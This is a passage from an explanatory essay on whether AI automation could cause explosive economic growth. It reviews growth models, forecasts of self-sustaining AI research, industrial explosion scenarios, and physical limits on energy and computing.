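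Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put this idea into the models that growth economists use. Davidson, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can reinvest the earnings from them. Labour was accumulable as long as more food meant more surviving children, which by his account stopped being true in the richest countries around 1880. A robot that could do any job more cheaply than a person would make labour accumulable again, so on this view AI would return the economy to the way it worked for most of history.

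Davidson found that many models built to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so the argument does not depend entirely on ancient data.

A standard equation shows what changes when machines can replace workers. Economists often write output as

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Davidson puts the exponent a at about 0.4. With technology and labour fixed, doubling K multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or 1.32. Each further doubling of capital costs twice as much as the last but raises output by less than that, so investment alone cannot keep growth going.

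If machines can do every job, investors can buy workers as well as tools, and doubling both doubles output. With K now standing for the two together, and with suitable units,

Y = A·K

Suppose people invest a share i of output, and a share w of the machines wears out each year. Then

growth rate of K = i·A − w

With constant technology, the economy now grows exponentially through investment alone. If technology improves, the growth rate itself rises, so growth becomes superexponential.

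For example, if people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and each dollar of machines produces 35 cents of output a year, capital grows by 2% a year. Doubling A raises this growth rate to 9%, and multiplying A by five raises it to 30%. If technology improves by 1% a year, a fivefold increase in A takes about 160 years. At 5% a year, it takes about 33 years.

### When research keeps the explosion going

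The simple model leaves out two things. Production also needs land, minerals and energy, which people cannot multiply at will, and better technology has to come from research. A fuller version uses two equations:

Y = A·K^a

growth rate of A = c·K^b/A^β

The exponents a and b measure how much machines contribute to production and to research. Land and human workers supply the rest, and their amounts are fixed here. As in Jones's model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

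Suppose K doubles. Research effort rises by a factor of 2^b, and technology improves faster for a while. Its growth rate is back where it started once A has risen by a factor of 2^(b/β). Output has then grown by a factor of 2^a from the extra machines and 2^(b/β) from the better technology. It has more than doubled if

a + b/β > 1

If the sum is above 1, each doubling of machines makes the next one faster, and growth accelerates. If the sum is below 1, the boost fades. Davidson writes the same condition for acceleration as b/(1 − a) > β. The table uses β = 3, close to the published estimate for the American economy.

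| What machines can do | a | b | a + b/β | Doubling machines multiplies output by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's share of production and research | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 1.45 | Fades |
| All research, but only today's share of production | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.62 | Fades |
| All production, but only today's share of research | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 2.05 | Barely accelerates |
| All production and all research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.30 | Accelerates |

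The first and last rows are Davidson's two cases. In his form of the condition, today's shares give 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, well below the required 3. Full automation gives 0.9/0.1, or 9. He leaves the remaining tenth for land and natural resources. If a and b are equal, growth starts to accelerate when both pass 0.75.

In this model, automating production raises growth more than automating research does, because research has steeply diminishing returns. If AI did all the world's science while people still ran the farms, factories and hospitals, the world would get richer, but growth would not become explosive unless ideas also became easier to find.

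An economy can meet this condition and still accelerate slowly. In the fully automated case, ignoring wear, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 9% of its current value. An economy that started at 3% a year would take roughly 230 years to reach 30%. For explosive growth to arrive this century, growth would have to jump when machines replaced workers, and the size of that jump depends mostly on what a machine worker costs.

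### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth beginning by 2100 at about 30%. He started from a 45% chance that by 2080 someone would develop a "virtual worker", an AI able to do any job a highly skilled person could do remotely. He thought such a system would soon lead to capable robots.

Given AI of this kind, he put an 80% chance on a tendency towards explosive growth and a 25% chance on some unforeseen bottleneck preventing it. Explosive growth would then be 60% likely with such AI (0.8 × 0.75), and multiplying by the 45% chance of getting such AI gives 27%. A small chance of an explosion from some other cause brings the total to about 30%.

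He put the probability of slow or slowing growth at about 40%, growth near its recent rate at 25%, and a smaller acceleration at 8%. He warned that on another day he might have put explosive growth anywhere between 15% and 60%. In the report's main text, he claims only that the probability is above 10%.

The 45% is the weakest estimate in the chain. It was a 2021 forecast about AI that relied mostly on an estimate of when enough computing power would become affordable. The 60% is less out of date because it depends on growth theory, but it has never been tested in a real economy.

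Economists who forecast growth had given far lower odds. In a survey published in 2018, experts expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and none gave even a 10% chance to an average above 6%. The organizers had shown them growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and had not asked about extreme outcomes. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers are evidence against an explosion, but they might have answered differently if asked what would happen after full automation.

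Davidson also adjusted Roodman's forecast, which starts from a growth rate about twice the real one. He measured how the growth rate had changed each time GWP rose by 60%. He then projected forward from actual recent growth by drawing at random from those changes, giving more weight to recent ones. The median date for the start of explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2093, though the adjusted forecast still gave a 10% chance that it would start by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never would. The adjusted model still assumes that the old feedback loop is working, so it is best read as a rough guide to the trend if something restores the loop.

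### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but that figure already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. His estimate conditional on advanced AI is 60%.

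Their first argument for an explosion is the increasing-returns condition. They take β to be 3.1 and assume investment can supply all research effort, which makes b equal to 1. Growth then accelerates if a is above 0.68. They consider this a fairly strong argument because such models also explain why growth sped up in Malthusian times and stopped speeding up when population growth slowed. They acknowledge that institutions may matter more than these models assume.

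The second argument needs no improvement in technology at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, the workforce can grow very fast simply because people keep buying more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu used American figures for labour and capital, with labour's share of output at 70%. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

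To estimate the actual cost, they assumed that an AI as capable as a person would need as much computing power as a human brain. A common central guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000 per worker, right at the limit.

An estimate this close to the threshold could easily be on the wrong side of it. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within the range of expert guesses, the cost rises to $150,000 and the result no longer holds. The formula also ignores wear, although the calculation assumes that chips last only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that wear of 30% a year would only double the required saving rate to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Robot bodies would add to the cost, and so would any rise in chip prices as demand grew.

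Falling prices strengthen the argument more than any of these details weaken it. The price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years. If that continued for a decade, even the $150,000 worker would cost about $9,400. AI systems might also need less computing power than a brain for the same work, and a company can train one good AI worker and copy it a million times.

More workers don't automatically make each person richer, however. If population and output both double, average income stays the same. If AI systems do the work but only people consume, output can rise tenfold only if people want ten times as much, or better things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this limit on demand would make an explosion harder without faster research, but they point out that many people would gladly consume as much as the rich do now, which would multiply output many times.

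### Tasks that machines can't do

Two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth. Farming once employed most people and now employs very few in rich countries. Food became cheap, and people spent their money on other things. Further progress in farming now adds little to total output because farming is such a small part of it.

Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in a 2017 paper. If every task is essential and people can only partly substitute one for another, the tasks that improve most slowly eventually limit how fast the economy grows. In Davidson's example, machines might make unlimited bread and cheese, but if a person has to assemble the cheese sandwiches, that person's speed limits how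 many get made.

Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument for an explosion puts numbers on this effect. Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, no amount of one task can make up for less of another. The table uses 0.5, which is near the low end of the cited estimates for machines and workers. The last column shows the same model's results if the remaining tasks get no extra workers.

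| Share of tasks that still need people | Rise in output if displaced workers move | Rise in output if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |

A hundredfold rise is a one-time gain, but it would be explosive if it happened quickly. It means growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, and less than 10% a year if spread over fifty. The size of the gain depends on how hard it is to do without the remaining tasks. If σ is one third, the hundredfold gain shrinks to 32-fold, or to about threefold if workers can't move.

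The table shows how economists can form opposite impressions of the same model. Free, unlimited output in a sector that makes up 2% of the economy raises total output by only a few percent. The enormous gains come when hardly any tasks are left for people. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good estimate of how many tasks would be left, and they consider this the weakest of their three arguments. They calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the American labour force.

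Charles Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti later built a model around "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output. They fitted it to the history of American automation and let machines gradually take over both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates slowly. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060. Machines improve quickly and take over more and more tasks, but output is still limited by the tasks left to people, who improve slowly.

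Davidson had answered the general objection in three ways. Machines might eventually do every task, since people have a finite set of abilities. Firms might reorganize their work to avoid the tasks that were hard to automate. Or growth might be very fast for a while before the remaining tasks became a large part of the economy. If human care for the elderly were the final bottleneck, for example, the rest of the economy could grow many times larger before care accounted for most spending.

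These are good reasons not to rule out an explosion, but the historical evidence favours Jones and Tonetti, because an economy with weak links has grown steadily through two centuries of automation. Their result depends on machines taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. An AI that could learn any job within a few years would break that assumption, and the disagreement is largely about whether such an AI is coming.

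Some tasks might stay human because people prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer, even if a machine does the job as well. Davidson doubts that this would stop an explosion everywhere, because any group without the preference could grow much faster than the others. If human services absorbed nearly all spending, governments would also be spending almost nothing on automated industries such as weapons, and he thinks some would refuse to do that. His argument is persuasive about rival states but less so about ordinary consumers, whose spending makes up most of GWP.

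### Whether ideas run out too fast

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case against a related claim, that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its supporters have not supplied it. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, that some step is likely to become a bottleneck, and that physics limits how far computers can improve. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement, as in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

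Davidson's models already include diminishing returns. In his fully automated case, ideas get harder to find at the rate measured for the modern American economy, and growth accelerates anyway because research effort grows even faster. His robots only have to match people and be cheap to copy, so linear progress in intelligence would be enough as long as it reached the human level. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply more directly to Davidson's case.

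Diminishing returns are also much milder in some fields than in the whole economy. Besides the low β for computer chips, Davidson cites data that imply a β of about 0.15 for machine-learning software. When β is below 1, machines that do all the research in a field can keep its progress accelerating even if people still do all the production. AI research could therefore accelerate by itself even when research in medicine or transport could not.

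The low figures come from measures such as transistor counts and test performance, which may overstate how useful the progress is. They also depend on the assumption that adding AI researchers helps as much as adding people with equipment. AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

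Diminishing returns might also be why growth stopped accelerating, in which case restoring the supply of researchers would not be enough to restart the acceleration. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because, in the models he examined, whether labour is accumulable determines whether growth accelerates, across a wide range of assumptions about research. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with β near 3 some of the older models are close to the point where acceleration stops.

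### Regulation and other brakes

Governments could prevent an explosion by limiting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider restrictions on very large training runs, bans on using AI without human supervision in courtrooms or hospitals, and copyright rules that deprive developers of data. Large data centres are easy to find, so AI is more practical to regulate than software that could run on any laptop.

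They still judge it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. It would have to be nearly worldwide and last for decades, even though anyone who defied it would gain enormously and better algorithms would keep making AI cheaper to train. They expect regulation to resemble the imperfect control of nuclear weapons more than the regulation of nuclear power. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

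The English example concerns a country trying to keep a technology for itself, which is harder than declining to use one. Local opposition can also slow construction without any global agreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. These cancellations fall far short of stopping AI, but they suggest that public opinion can raise its cost.

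A simpler objection is that 30% growth is unheard of. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, even though it could copy technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out earlier accelerations. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first date is unreliable because the data are poor, but the last is solid and is enough to show that growth can rise tenfold.

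### Does AI research now sustain itself?

Companies already use AI systems to build better ones, so researchers can begin to measure part of this feedback loop. Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an AI evaluation organization, asked under what conditions the process would keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or human staff, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating the research is neither necessary for this nor enough to guarantee it.

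The feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems make research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the second quantity caused by a 1% change in the first. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

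They used an elasticity of 1 for the link from research to algorithms. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, meaning that each year a given level of ability took a third as much computing power to train, and the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had also been roughly tripling. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.

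That leaves the effect of capability on research. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for improvements in algorithms to sustain themselves. If each point on the index made research 15% more productive, a 1% improvement in algorithms would raise research effort by about 1%, which would bring another 1% improvement, and so on.

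They then roughly estimated the real effect. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from the AI company Anthropic gained 16 points. Studies at the start of the period had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, but by April 2026 Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

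At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms still leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.3%, then 0.2%, and so on in shrinking rounds that bring the total to rather more than twice the original improvement. Feedback this strong can make AI progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but it can't keep progress accelerating if companies stop adding staff and computing power.

The comparison between 9% and 15% could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from people's opinions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineering is only part of research, so a fourfold gain there means a smaller gain overall.

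However, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, because the latest models may help researchers much more per point than earlier ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities.

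Other figures from the companies show that the use of AI in research is rising quickly. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing that went to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure what goes into research, and a laboratory could spend 100 times as much on AI but make only slightly more progress.

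Anthropic measured its models' judgement by comparing their research decisions with those of its staff. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This measure is more relevant than the amount of code or spending, but choosing the better of two given options isn't the same as thinking of a good experiment.

### Why a burst of AI progress might not last

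Some kinds of AI research are much easier to automate than others. An agent can test whether a change makes a program run faster within minutes, but testing a new design for a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The agent finds the easiest improvements first, as the robot picks the lowest apples, so rapid early progress is weak evidence of how many of the harder improvements it can reach.

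Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, the total needed falls only by half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

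Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Many past advances helped large models far more than small ones, so a laboratory that found new methods might have to wait for new data centres before it could benefit. Funding for those data centres is limited. If spending on AI computing started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would equal all of world output in just over four years.

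Forecasters and people at the AI companies disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In a small survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His estimate could be consistent with the survey, since a system might build its successor no faster than people would.

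### From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. Narrow capabilities are enough to sustain the acceleration in research. Machines could become superhuman at writing software and proving theorems, where answers are easy to check, while remaining poor at running a building site.

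Conversely, AI could raise growth without improving itself, if companies gradually put existing systems to work across the economy. Higher output would pay for more chips and generate more data, which would in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their theory but leave it out of their calibration. They expect it to be slower, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a gain in AI capability raises GDP.

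So far, AI's effect on the economy has been small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Both amount to less than half a percentage point a year, while explosive growth would mean at least 30% a year.

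Executives may not notice gains that reach their customers as better or cheaper services. A technology's economic effects can also take decades to appear, as they did when factories had to reorganize around electric motors. But an explosion should be visible in some part of the economy before it dominates GWP. In a paper published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed seven signs to look for in American data, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five pointed away from an explosion. The other two pointed toward one, but they were changing so slowly that it would not arrive until around 2100.

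Nordhaus's data ended years before AI agents began to write software, so his results can't be used to predict what these systems will do. His tests are still useful because they can detect changes in the whole economy. The figures from AI companies cover only a few thousand people in an unusual industry, who work mostly on computers. For growth to change, machines would have to take over much of the work in the rest of the economy.

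## How fast an explosion could go, and whether it would reach technological maturity

Even if machines restored the supply of researchers, the acceleration might take technology a long way or fade after a few years. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which researches how advanced AI might change the world, expect it to go a long way. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

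To show what that pace would mean, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. People would then have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

### From research effort to technology

The estimate starts from trends in AI as they stood in early 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Where the figure comes from |
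|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5 times | Estimates, many of them informal |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times | Statistical estimate |
| Efficiency of running a model of given ability | 10 times | Falling prices, checked on one test |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | Inferred from the stock of chips and company revenue |
| Human research effort | 4% | Measured from research spending |

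Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25, so each year companies could run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. They argue that once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the same rate as AI research effort.

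The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort compares growth rates of 2,400% and 4% a year. The ratio is about 80 if we compare doubling times instead, which are under three months for AI effort and about 18 years for human effort. Critics have also objected that the AI figure includes improvements in hardware and software, while the human figure leaves out the better computers people use. This objection weakens the 600-fold figure, but the rest of the argument depends on how fast AI effort grows after it matches human effort.

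The paper gives two scenarios for that period, both guesses. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up progress in its own software. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles every year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (One passage gives ten billion-fold, but the smaller figure appears in the table of scenarios and matches the growth rate.) In the aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

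More effort does not bring progress in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's equation with one addition:

growth rate of A = c·R^λ/A^β

As before, A is technology, R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundredfold increase in researchers counts as only about a thirtyfold increase. β is 2.4 here instead of 3.1, since λ now accounts for part of the fall in research productivity. The values of λ and β both come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed a value for λ and then estimated β from the data.

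With human research effort growing 4% a year, the equation gives technological progress of 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate makes technology about 3.5 times as productive.

Making progress ten times as fast overnight would require research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find, effort would then have to grow 40% a year, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. In total, effort would grow about 620-fold. If effort rose steadily instead of jumping at the start, it would have to roughly double every year.

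The conservative scenario far exceeds this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would make technology about 50 times as productive, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. Solving the equation continuously with the same constants gives slightly less, about 280 years.

That is a modest gain from a ten-million-fold increase in research effort. Human research effort already grows tenfold every 59 years, so it would increase that much anyway in about 410 years. The same increase within a decade yields less than 410 years of progress because most of the new researchers arrive near the end and have little time to work.

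### Where experiments hold back thought

All this assumes that thinking can substitute for everything else researchers do. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people or machines to run the experiments, and some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. The table shows how much progress a decade would bring under different assumptions. Except where noted, the figures are calculated from the equations and constants in the paper.

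| Research effort over the decade | Assumption about research | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 25-fold a year | Thinking can replace everything else | 660 |
| Grows fivefold a year | Thinking can replace everything else | 280 |
| Grows fivefold a year | More duplication (λ = 0.5, with β adjusted to match) | 220 |
| Thinking grows fivefold a year | Laboratories and equipment stay fixed | 170 |
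| Grows fivefold a year | More and more work has to wait for experiments | 70 |
| Unlimited thinking from the first day | Equipment stays fixed and is hard to replace | 19 |

The fourth row follows MacAskill and Moorhouse's adjustment for physical constraints. They estimate that thinking accounts for 70% of research, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour, and assume that more thinking can fairly easily make up for missing equipment. With this adjustment, a century's worth of progress could still comfortably fit in a decade.

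The case may not hold under the fifth row's rule, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Under this rule, researchers do the easily divided tasks first, and each tenfold increase in their number adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten million-fold increase would raise growth in technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, and concede that the case "no longer seems clear". But growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which gives 70 years of progress at the original rate, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

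The last row, which is not in the paper, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and equipment, the same value as in the earlier example of machines and workers. Even unlimited thinking would then raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold, because 30% of the work still depends on a fixed stock of equipment. Nobody has measured this elasticity for machines that think far more than people do, yet it matters more to the result than whether AI effort grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

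MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the amount of equipment would not stay fixed, because people would build more as its value rose sharply. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also advance so quickly that average progress would be high even if medicine made no progress. These are good reasons to reject the last row as a forecast. They are less persuasive for experiments that must be done in sequence, since extra laboratories don't help a researcher who is waiting for a result.

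AI researchers are divided about a similar claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, and this answer has hardly changed since 2016. These are opinions from people who know more about AI than about economic growth.

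### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Designs have little effect outside a computer until they are built. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how fast physical production could grow once AI can direct it. They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an explosion in AI research and to be slower at first, because physical work is harder to automate and factories take longer to build than AI models take to train.

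In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. They put the combined gain at about tenfold. The estimate probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. The gain also happens only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

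The second stage removes that limit. Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including mining, construction and making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories together can produce another set like themselves. The rate of growth then depends on how long the machines take to double in number.

In the third stage, very small machines build things atom by atom. Small objects can take in materials faster relative to their weight, which is partly why bacteria multiply faster than elephants. Researchers have no working example of a general-purpose system that manufactures this way, so this stage is much more speculative than the others.

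### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for robot factories in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing added about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment it used. If all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. They then suppose that superhuman management would make this two to four times faster, and estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

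The 48 cents is based on measured data, but it leaves out much of what a self-sufficient industry would need. Factories buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, whose equipment would have to double too. The speed-up from better management is a guess.

In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as an excellent worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because doubling the number of robots would require new factories, and building those quickly would be expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would remove some labour costs.

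This calculation values the robot's work at present wages, but a large supply of robots would drive those wages down. It shows that investors would badly want the first robots. How fast the millionth or billionth could be built depends on physical production, and wages are a poor guide to that.

The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which automated factories take two years to build their equivalent and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing so, which gives a doubling time of about two and a half years. By comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, but they were small industries drawing on a much larger economy. An industrial explosion would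 have to double that larger economy too.

### Why later doublings might be shorter

Goods usually get cheaper as firms gain experience making them. If robots became twice as easy to make, the same number of robots could build twice as many new ones each year, and their growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar find that, across a range of industries, production mostly has to double one to five times before costs halve. For the economy as a whole, it has to double about three times.

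With three, each doubling takes 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine and a half months and the third takes seven and a half. This is the hyperbolic pattern again, with a scale effect of one third, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. The formula has to fail before then, as with world output.

Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to estimate a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Under ideal conditions, two fruit flies can become about 200 within eight days, a doubling time of roughly a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. Since both animals have brains and can move things around, Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a plausible minimum doubling time for machines.

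Fruit flies, however, are weak evidence about factories. They live on sugar and yeast that other organisms have already made, while machines would have to start from rock, air and sunlight. A fly also doesn't have to produce anything except more flies. Davidson and Hadshar accept that flies might be too simple to rebuild an economy, and that nobody can program a fly's brain the way they can program a chip. Flies prove only that complicated things can multiply quickly when they have the right food.

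The experience curves are also a poor guide to the extreme case. The note estimates how short doubling times might become if the number of humanoid robots grew a billion-fold, from fewer than 100,000 to 10¹⁴. Its three versions of the calculation give final doubling times of a few days, a few hours and less than a second. The last, absurd result comes from extending curves for products such as chemicals and electronics far beyond any experience. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single kind of machine or infrastructure that failed to get cheaper could delay all the others.

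### How soon growth would meet a limit on energy

The 10¹⁴ robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the earth, which can serve as an example target. Sunlight supplies about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so 5% is 8.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 470 times the 1.8 × 10¹³ watts people use now. Since 2⁹ is 512, energy use would have to double almost nine times to reach that level.

This takes about 178 years if the doubling time is 20 years, and just under nine years if it is one year. If the first doubling takes a year and later ones shorten as in the experience curve above, it takes a little over four years. These times assume that energy use grows as fast as production.

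An explosion could thus use up most of its room to grow on Earth within a decade, leaving very little time for research that needs decades of observation. If the same 8.5 × 10¹⁵ watts came from nuclear fusion instead of sunlight, it would add about 7% to the heat Earth absorbs and warm the planet by around 5°C, before any climate feedbacks.

### How far AI is from its own limits

AI systems could also stop improving because they are approaching the limits of computing. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three ways of getting more from AI: better software, better chips and more chips. It measures all three in effective computing power.

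| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | Time each round takes now |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times | About three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | about 10⁶ times | Many months to produce a new stock of chips |
| Chip production on earth | about 10⁵ times | Years to build new chip factories |
| Chip production using all the sun's energy | a further 10⁹ times | Not estimated |

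Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough research note, gives the calculations. For software, it assumes that a future model as capable as a person will take 10²⁹ operations to train. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴, so the model would be 100,000 times less efficient. The note then multiplies this gap by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ for improvements on the brain, which evolved under biological constraints and spends little of its time studying. The total possible efficiency gain is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle. Every step is a guess, including the computing power needed to train a human-level model.

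The estimate for chips has a firmer basis because it rests on Landauer's limit. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about three-million-fold. This is more than the 150,000-fold calculated earlier, mainly because Forethought assumes that each operation erases ten bits instead of a thousand. The note cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present way of making chips could improve only about 200-fold, so further gains would need a different kind of technology.

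For chip production, the note assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity, now between 0.1% and 0.3%, could grow about a hundredfold. It also assumes that solar power on earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

The limits on earth, multiplied together, allow effective computing power to grow by a factor of about 10²³. But capability has risen much more slowly than computing power. Davidson and colleagues count each thousandfold increase in effective computing power as one step like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. On this measure, growth by a factor of 10²³ is about eight steps.

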